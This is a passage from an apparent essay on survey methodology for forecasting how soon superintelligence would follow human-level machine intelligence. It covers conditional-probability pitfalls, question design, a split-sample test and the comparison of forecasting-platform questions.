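One pair of ESPAI questions looks like a natural test of whether respondents accepted the assumption. In the first, respondents are asked to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the second, they give the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, with no assumption about HLMI.

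If AI causes human extinction, it will presumably do so after something like HLMI exists in most cases. If so, respondents who accept the assumption should give a higher probability in the first question than in the second, because the first question excludes futures without HLMI. Respondents who instead factor in their doubt that HLMI will come should give about the same probability in both.

The results fit neither prediction. In 2023 the median was 5 percent for both questions, but the mean was 9 percent with the assumption and 16 percent without it. In 2022 the means were 14 and 16 percent. Assuming HLMI seems to have lowered respondents' estimates of extinction, which it shouldn't do. Respondents who counted their doubt about HLMI in their answers can't explain this, because that doubt would at most cancel the effect of the assumption. The difference probably comes from the format, since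 the question with the assumption had people divide 100 percent among five outcomes, which leaves less room for an extreme one. Whatever the cause, the difference is larger than any effect of the assumption, so this pair of questions can't show whether respondents accepted it.

A related result is a reason for caution about the algebra above. In 2022 the median probability of extinction caused by humans' failure to control AI was 10 percent, while the median for extinction caused by AI in any way was 5 percent, although the first is only one form of the second. AI Impacts suggested that this could be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions, or to the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge a detailed and typical story more probable than a vague one. The medians were the same in 2023, with 661 and 1,321 answers, which makes chance a less likely explanation.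 The same heuristic may affect lag answers, because "HLMI will exist, and superintelligence will follow" is a more detailed story than "superintelligence will exist", and some respondents may find it more convincing for that reason. Doubt about the assumption would then lower their answers while the added detail raised them.

### How people judge "if" statements

Psychologists have studied the same mistake with simpler materials. Evans, Handley and Over (2003), in *Conditionals and Conditional Probability*, told people how many cards of each kind were in a pack. They then asked how likely a claim such as "if the card is yellow then it has a circle printed on it" was to be true of a card drawn at random.

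Suppose a pack has 40 yellow cards with circles, 10 yellow cards with diamonds and 50 red cards. If a card is yellow, the chance that it has a circle is 40 / 50 = 80 percent. The chance that a card is yellow and has a circle is 40 percent. Someone who gives the second figure when asked for the first has included the chance that the card isn't yellow, just as a respondent to the lag question might include the chance that HLMI never exists.

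About half of the participants gave the conditional probability, and a large minority gave the joint one. Oberauer and Wilhelm (2003), in *The Meaning(s) of Conditionals*, used similar frequency information and found a similar split, with most people giving the conditional probability and a sizeable minority the joint one.

Later work suggests that the joint answer is often a first reaction. In *How People Interpret Conditionals*, Fugard, Pfeifer and colleagues (2011) showed people the six sides of a die, painted with coloured shapes, and asked how sure they were that an "if" statement would hold for the side that landed upward. Over 71 trials, the share giving the conditional probability rose from around 40 percent to nearly 80 percent, and most of those who switched had started with the joint probability. *Thinking About Conditionals* (Evans, Handley and colleagues, 2007) found that people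 who scored higher on a test of general intelligence were more likely to give the conditional probability.

The subject matter may also make a difference. *The Probability of Causal Conditionals* (Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues, 2007) used "if" statements about real-world causes and effects instead of cards. People's own conditional probabilities were by far the best predictor of how likely they thought those statements were.

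Most of this is reassuring about lag questions. Machine-learning researchers work with conditional probabilities every day, and the statement that superintelligence will follow HLMI is closer to a causal claim than to a claim about cards. Survey respondents also read the instruction to assume HLMI in one sentence and the question about superintelligence in the next. This probably makes the joint reading less likely than a single "if" sentence does, although the experiments above didn't test it.

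On the other hand, ESPAI respondents see the lag question only once, and people in the dice experiment needed practice before most of them gave the conditional probability. Participants in a card experiment also have no reason to object to the premise, because they know that some of the cards are yellow, whereas someone answering the lag question may believe that HLMI will never exist.

Even a pessimistic reading of the experiments implies a fairly small bias. If 40 percent of respondents to the lag question lowered their answers because they gave HLMI only an 80 percent chance of ever existing, an average that should have been 75 percent would be 69 percent.

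### Answering about a different scenario

Folding keeps the surveyor's scenario but discounts it, whereas some respondents may replace the scenario with one they find easier to believe. Economists know this problem from surveys that ask what people would pay for things not sold in shops, such as cleaner air or a new medical programme. Some respondents reject the scenario outright, for example because they don't believe the programme would work, and say they would pay nothing. Their zero looks like a low valuation but expresses disbelief, as Bishop's did.

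Other respondents change the scenario without saying so. Cameron, DeShazo and Johnson (2011), in *Scenario Adjustment in Stated Preference Research*, studied a survey about programmes that reduce the risk of illness. Some people assumed that a programme would work differently for them than the survey described. The researchers used answers to follow-up questions about these assumptions to correct their estimates of how much people valued the programmes.

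Respondents to a lag question could do the same with HLMI. Someone who can't believe in a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people might picture one that does most office work. They would then be estimating the time to superintelligence from a less capable machine. That would lower their probability that it arrives within 30 years, even if they assumed the machine exists, as instructed, and didn't let any doubt about that affect their answer.

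Respondents who adjust the scenario are harder to detect than those who refuse it. A surveyor can look for zeros to find refusals, but a respondent who has pictured a weaker machine than the question describes will give an ordinary-looking answer.

### Learning that HLMI exists or imposing it

Respondents who fully accept the assumption can still do so in two ways that lead to different answers. If you learn that a barometer's needle has dropped, you will expect rain, because low air pressure causes both. But if somebody pushed the needle down with a finger, its position gives you no new reason to expect rain.

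Philosophers illustrate the same distinction with a pair of sentences that goes back to Ernest Adams's *Subjunctive and Indicative Conditionals* (1970). Anyone who knows that somebody shot Kennedy will agree that if Oswald didn't do it, someone else did. The same person may well doubt that if Oswald hadn't done it, someone else would have. We judge the first sentence by supposing we have learned a fact and adjusting our other beliefs to fit it, and the second by changing one event and leaving its background as it was.

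For the lag question, learning that HLMI exists should change what a respondent believes about how hard it is to build intelligent machines. Imposing HLMI on the world shouldn't. Take an invented person who is unsure which of two kinds of world we live in:

| Building intelligence is | Probability | Chance that HLMI ever exists | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
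| Easy | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Hard | 40% | 50% | 0% |

This person gives HLMI a 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80 percent chance of ever existing. If they learn that HLMI exists, the probability of the easy world rises to 0.6 / 0.8 = 75 percent, because HLMI always appears there but appears in only half of the hard cases. The chance of superintelligence within 30 years also rises to 75 percent. If they instead imagine HLMI being introduced from outside, the easy world stays at 60 percent, so their answer is 60 percent.

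The learned answer is the conditional probability, which the date calculation requires. Multiplying it by the 80 percent chance of HLMI gives 60 percent, the correct chance that both events happen. Doing the same with the imposed answer gives 48 percent, which is too low.

These are the same figures as in the first example of folded-in doubt. A respondent who believes 75 percent could write 60 because they folded in their doubt, or because they accepted the assumption completely but treated HLMI as imposed on the world instead of as evidence about it. The exact match between the two answers depends on the extreme numbers in the table. If superintelligence had a 25 percent chance of following HLMI in the hard world, the learned answer would be 81 percent, the imposed answer 70 and the folded answer 65. Even then, a surveyor with only one answer from each person couldn't tell which of the three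 it was.

The imposed answer isn't always lower. In 2012, 29 percent of respondents thought that whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software, was among the approaches most likely to contribute to HLMI. The figure was 46 percent in the AGI conference group and zero among the highly cited TOP100 authors. Someone who thinks copying a brain is the only practical route to HLMI would infer from HLMI's existence that somebody had copied one. People might be able to run such a copy without understanding how it works, which could make it hard to improve. Learning that HLMI exists would therefore give this person a reason to expect a longer lag.

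The two kinds of supposition can also lead people to place HLMI at different times. Someone who supposes they have learned that HLMI will exist can place it in the years they already thought most likely, with the computing power they expect by then. Someone who imposes HLMI on their picture of the world has to choose when it arrives, and may well choose the present, with today's chips and data centres.

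The surveys' wording mostly suggests that respondents should treat the assumption as something they have learned. "Assume that HLMI will exist at some point" is about the actual future, whereas the questions about halved inputs use "imagine" to introduce a past that didn't happen. But Müller and Bostrom's version adds "for the purpose of this question", which could encourage respondents to assume HLMI without changing their other beliefs.

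This may be what happened with Bishop. If he had learned that HLMI existed, he would have had to conclude that his argument against it was wrong, with no particular reason to expect progress to stop there. If he instead assumed HLMI and kept the argument, the machine would be an inexplicable exception, and he could reasonably expect nothing better to follow. His zero may then be a coherent answer to the lag question, but it would still be the wrong number to use in calculating a date.

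## Writing and reporting a better question

To distinguish doubt about HLMI from belief in a long lag, a surveyor has to ask about each separately. That takes more questions, and researchers will spend perhaps fifteen minutes on a survey. Some of the changes below also make the new answers harder to compare with those collected since 2012.

### Whether, then when

The survey should first ask whether HLMI will ever exist. Respondents can then state any doubt before they have to assume HLMI in the lag question, and the analyst gets a probability that the date calculation needs anyway. Asking about "ever" matches the assumption in the lag question, but no future event could prove wrong a respondent who is confident that HLMI will exist. Asking about a cut-off year such as 2100 instead makes the forecast checkable, but the lag question must then also assume HLMI before that year, or the two answers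 can't be multiplied.

The next thing to ask is when HLMI will arrive, supposing that it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is a good model for both steps. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked its standing panel of AI experts how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked in what year they expected this, if it happened. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that it would happen and 2050 as the expected year, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The panel's superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

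The year 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. For someone who holds both of the experts' medians, the forecast without that assumption is:

P(AGI by year t) = 0.8 × P(AGI by year t | AGI before 2100)

The unconditional probability by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent. It reaches 50 percent when the conditional forecast reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5 percent, so this person's unconditional median is the 62.5th percentile of the conditional forecast. That percentile lies halfway between the 50th (2050) and the 75th (2065), so if the probability rises evenly between them, the median is about 2057. For someone who answered 60 percent to the first question, the median would be the 83rd percentile of the conditional forecast, and someone who answered less than 50 percent has no median year before 2100.

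A subheading in the institute's own post omits the condition and reports that experts have "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". The post also defines AGI in two ways. The main text defines it as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A footnote instead refers to top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks and doesn't mention cost.

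If the panel decides whether AGI exists, the institute will avoid an argument over whether some future system meets the definition. But the answers will then be forecasts of what panelists will believe, and panelists might take years to agree on whether an existing system is AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a nearer cut-off, the end of 2050, in its next survey, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before then. For AGI, a 2050 cut-off would group people who expect it in 2055 with people who expect it never to come.

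### What the lag question has to fix

The lag question comes third. It needs one starting milestone and one end point, both defined on the same screen. AI Impacts repeats its definition of HLMI on that screen, but a surveyor can improve on its end point by defining it by tasks, as HLMI is, and counting only performance, not cost. The new answers would not be directly comparable with earlier ESPAI answers, so a surveyor with enough respondents should give the old wording to a random part of the sample.

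"Vastly better" also needs a measure. One option, adapted from the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence, is to compare the machine's lead over the best people with the best people's lead over ordinary people. Respondents can at least picture the second gap in their own job. The definition has to exclude tasks with a ceiling, such as copying out an address, because no machine can be far better at them than a careful clerk.

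The question should also specify when HLMI arrives in the scenario. If all respondents picture it arriving today, differences between their answers reflect their views about the step from HLMI to superintelligence. But an analyst can't combine those answers with a forecast of HLMI dates. For that, respondents have to picture HLMI arriving when they expect it, so they will have different worlds in mind. The surveyor can at least ask each of them which year they pictured.

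A longer survey could ask for the lag twice, first supposing that HLMI arrives in 2030 and then that it arrives in 2060. Comparing the answers would show whether respondents think the lag depends on the arrival date, which is unknown from existing surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends a similar approach for policy. It argues that a probability alone gives officials little information about whether their decisions would change it, and calls for forecasts under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. A lag question could suppose, for example, that HLMI arrives while a treaty limits the computing power that companies can use. But each scenario adds a question about something few respondents have considered.

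All three questions should include the same sentence about disruption, unlike those in the 2012 survey and ESPAI. The phrase "major negative disruption" in those surveys also leaves it unclear whether a deliberate slowdown counts, since someone who wants governments to restrict AI might not call a restriction negative. With this shared sentence, respondents would answer all three questions assuming no major setbacks. Another question, on how likely such a setback is, would let the analyst account for that risk.

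### Ways out and more points

The existing lag questions don't offer three answers that some respondents need. Respondents who expect superintelligence by the time HLMI exists need "no lag", and those who expect HLMI but no superintelligence need "never". Those who would otherwise enter a zero in protest, as Bishop did, need "I cannot suppose this".

That last option will remove mostly sceptics from the lag results, and some tired respondents will use it to skip the question. Asking for a short reason would discourage this. The surveyor should also report how many people chose the option and how likely they had said HLMI was ever to exist.

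To narrow down the median lag, a surveyor can keep the 2- and 30-year points for comparison with earlier surveys and add points at 10 and 100 years. It may also help to ask people to divide 100 percent among periods, since some ESPAI respondents seem to have done this when they were supposed to give running totals. Müller and Bostrom used this format for their question on the impact of HLMI, and their form showed the sum in green if it was 100 and in red otherwise. However, people tend to put some probability in every box, so including many boxes for short lags will shift probability towards them.

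### A specimen

> For every question on this page, assume that no war, disaster or government restriction stops or greatly slows scientific work.
>
> High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Think about what machines could do, not about what employers have adopted.
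>
> Superintelligence exists when machines are far better than the best human workers at every task that leaves room for improvement, including physical tasks. "Far better" means that machines are at least as far ahead of the best workers as the best workers are ahead of typical ones. Lower cost does not count.
>
> 1. How likely is it that HLMI will ever exist? (0 to 100 percent)
> 2. Suppose that HLMI will exist. By what year is there a 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90 percent chance that it exists?
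> 3. Keep supposing that HLMI will exist, and leave out any doubts you gave in question 1. Picture it arriving when you would expect it to, in the world you expect by then. How long after HLMI first exists will superintelligence first exist? Divide 100 percent among these answers:
>    - no lag (superintelligence exists by the time HLMI does)
>    - up to 2 years
>    - more than 2 and up to 10 years
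>    - more than 10 and up to 30 years
>    - more than 30 and up to 100 years
>    - more than 100 years
>    - never
>
>    Or tick "I cannot suppose this" and tell us why.
> 4. What year did you picture for the arrival of HLMI in question 3?
> 5. Do you have any comments on how you understood these questions?

Suppose someone answers 80 percent to question 1 and enters 5, 10, 20, 25, 15, 5 and 20 percent, from top to bottom, in question 3. These add up to a 15 percent chance of superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI, 35 percent within 10 and 60 percent within 30, so the median lag is between 10 and 30 years. The remaining 40 percent is half waits of more than 30 years and half "never", a split that ESPAI's form would not record. The chance that superintelligence will ever exist, if nothing disrupts science, is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent.

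Question 4 would identify people who pictured HLMI arriving today. Question 5 copies an optional box that AI Impacts puts after each group of questions, next to another box that asks which considerations mattered. The surveyor should still have a few researchers think aloud while they fill in the form, because question 3's instruction to leave out doubts might confuse people who had none.

### A split-sample test

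Respondents may not follow even careful wording. One way to check is to give different questions to random groups from the same sample.

| Group | What it answers | What the analyst gets |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | Questions 1 to 4 | A date forecast calculated from each person's answers |
| Date | The chance that superintelligence exists by 2035, 2050, 2075 and 2100 | A stated date forecast |
| Both | Both sets, in random order | A calculated and a stated forecast for each person |

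The date group should see the same definition of superintelligence and the same sentence about disruption. It should answer question 1 after its own question, so that the analyst can compare people with similar doubts about HLMI. ESPAI could easily include this design because AI Impacts already assigns respondents at random at each stage of the survey, except that each person keeps either fixed years or fixed probabilities throughout, to reduce confusion.

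If the forecasts calculated for the lag group are lower than those stated by the date group, respondents may have included their doubt about HLMI in their lag answers. If so, the gap should be close to zero among people who are nearly sure of HLMI and should grow as their answer to question 1 falls. If the gap is the same size at every level of doubt, that would suggest another cause, such as a link between date and lag that the calculation ignores.

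If the calculated forecasts are higher than the direct ones, that would suggest either that thinking through the steps makes superintelligence more believable, or that people asked directly for a date overlook the route through HLMI. The test couldn't distinguish between these explanations or show which forecast is more accurate. If the two forecasts match, the lag question has probably worked, although two errors could have cancelled out.

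Answers from the group that gets both sets of questions show whether individuals are consistent. If their two forecasts agree but those of the separate groups don't, people are probably adjusting the second answer to fit the first, and the analyst should rely on whichever set each person saw first. If one person's two forecasts disagree, that person isn't combining probabilities as the formula does. The surveyor could show them the calculated forecast and ask which they would keep, though some will choose the calculated one only because it looks authoritative.

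The test needs a large sample. In the earlier example of folded-in doubt, the analyst calculated 48 percent where the right figure was 60. If 40 percent of a group with those beliefs fold in their doubt, the average falls to 55.2, a shortfall of 4.8 points. With the 35-point standard deviation of the 2012 answers, and the usual standards of a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (which give the factor 2.8), the number needed is:

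people per group = 2 × (2.8 × 35 / 4.8)² ≈ 830

Three groups would take about 2,500 people, nearly as many as answered ESPAI in 2023. Paying them $50 each, as AI Impacts has paid its respondents, would cost $125,000. A surveyor with less money should run only the group that answers both sets, because comparing two answers from the same person removes most of the variation between people.

### Dates, platforms and finer steps

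The simplest alternative is to ask directly when superintelligence will arrive, as Etzioni did in 2016. Asking for probabilities by several named years, as in the date group above, works better than his few broad periods, but the answers don't show how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI.

Forecasting sites ask lag questions too. The Metaculus question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), written by the user casens, asks for the time until "the first superintelligent AI". Forecasters give a probability distribution over lags from 0.033 months (about a day) to 600 months (50 years). The bottom of the scale works as a "no lag" answer. The top, which held 12.1 percent of the probability in mid-2025, doesn't distinguish very long lags from "never".

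In late October 2026 the median lag on Metaculus was 28.1 months, from 357 forecasters, and the middle half of the probability lay between 8.45 and 117 months. A year earlier the median was 32.6 months. The Metaculus forecast looks much faster than ESPAI's, in which the median respondent gives superintelligence only a 10 percent chance within two years. Part of the difference comes from the milestones. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) describes the starting point as a single system that can pass a Turing test, score at least 600 on the mathematics section of the SAT, do well on a set of language problems and play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The post calls this easier than being fully human-level.

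Metaculus counts an AI as superintelligent if it can do any task that people could do in 2021 as well as the best of them, including professional sport, or can design agents that do. The AI is allowed up to seven days to acquire an ability it lacks. ESPAI's HLMI has to do every task better than human workers, so the 28 months may end at about the point where the lag in ESPAI's question begins.

Metaculus plans to settle the question in 2200, based on media and historical consensus. Until then, we can only check the forecasts against one another. The October median for weakly general AI was September 2027, and adding the median lag of 28.1 months puts superintelligence in January 2030. That is ten months before the median for the first general AI, which has to pass stricter tests. But a machine that could do everything as well as the best people should pass those tests too. Sums of medians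 tend to come out too early, and only 357 people forecast the lag, compared with about 1,900 for general AI.

Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) has the same starting point but ends at a "superintelligent oracle". An oracle, in the usual sense, only answers questions, so this is presumably an easier standard to meet. In October 2025 the question's median forecast was 22.4 months, ten months shorter than the median for superintelligent AI.

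One question on Manifold, where users bet play money, is whether six months or fewer will pass between the site's users declaring AGI and declaring superintelligence. Users vote every month on whether each exists, and the count starts in the first month when more of them vote yes than no on AGI. The polls leave both terms undefined, except that the system doesn't have to manipulate the physical world. The question can resolve soon, but it measures the time between two changes in users' opinion. If users recognise AGI late and superintelligence promptly, the lag will look shorter than it was.

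Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* shows the problems with combining several questions into one. It asks for the year of a scenario that requires both superintelligence within six months of AGI and significant disruption to society or the environment in the same period. Its latest option is "After 2030 / Never". At one point that option stood at 84 percent and "Before 2030" at 20 percent, a total of 104 percent, even though neither option covers 2030 itself.

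Surveyors can also ask about smaller steps instead of the single jump from HLMI to superintelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked about AI's growing role in AI research, the mechanism that would drive a rapid explosion in AI capabilities.

Asking about small steps soon shows whether forecasters underestimate the pace of progress. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that any AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, more than four fifths of the increase that experts expected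 for the rest of the year. Forecasts of the lag can't be checked that quickly. But a survey of small steps needs many more questions, and someone still has to connect the last step to superintelligence.

### Reporting the answer

A reader needs eight things to interpret a lag result. The table applies them to the claim in Müller and Bostrom's abstract that experts expect AI to "move on to superintelligence in less than 30 years thereafter".

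| What to report | The abstract's sentence | What the article supports |
|---|---|---|
| The assumption | Missing | HLMI will exist at some point; no sentence about disruption |
| The starting milestone, as worded | "Thereafter", meaning after an undefined HLMI | A machine does most professions at least as well as a typical human |
| The end point, as worded | "Superintelligence" | Machine intelligence greatly surpasses every human in most professions |
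| Every period, with its probability | 30 years, without a probability | 10 percent within 2 years, 75 percent within 30 |
| The kind of average, and the spread | Missing | Medians; the 30-year mean was 62 percent, and group medians ran from 50 to 90 |
| Who answered, how many and when | "Experts" | 170 replies to 549 invitations, from November 2012 to about May 2013; no separate count for the lag question |
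| The ways out, and how many people took them | Missing | The lag question offered none |
| Whether respondents or analysts produced any date | No date | Respondents dated HLMI but not superintelligence |

The abstract does mention elsewhere that the survey went to four groups in 2012 and 2013. A version that passes all eight checks is longer:

In 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups with an interest in AI to assume that machines will one day carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. Among about 170 respondents, the median estimate was a 10 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of that point, and a 75 percent chance within 30 years. The group medians for 30 years ranged from 50 to 90 percent. The form had no "never" option, and nobody gave a date for superintelligence.

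A one-line headline could be "If human-level AI arrives, experts see a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years". It leaves out most of the table, including the disagreement between the groups, but keeps the "if" and the probability.
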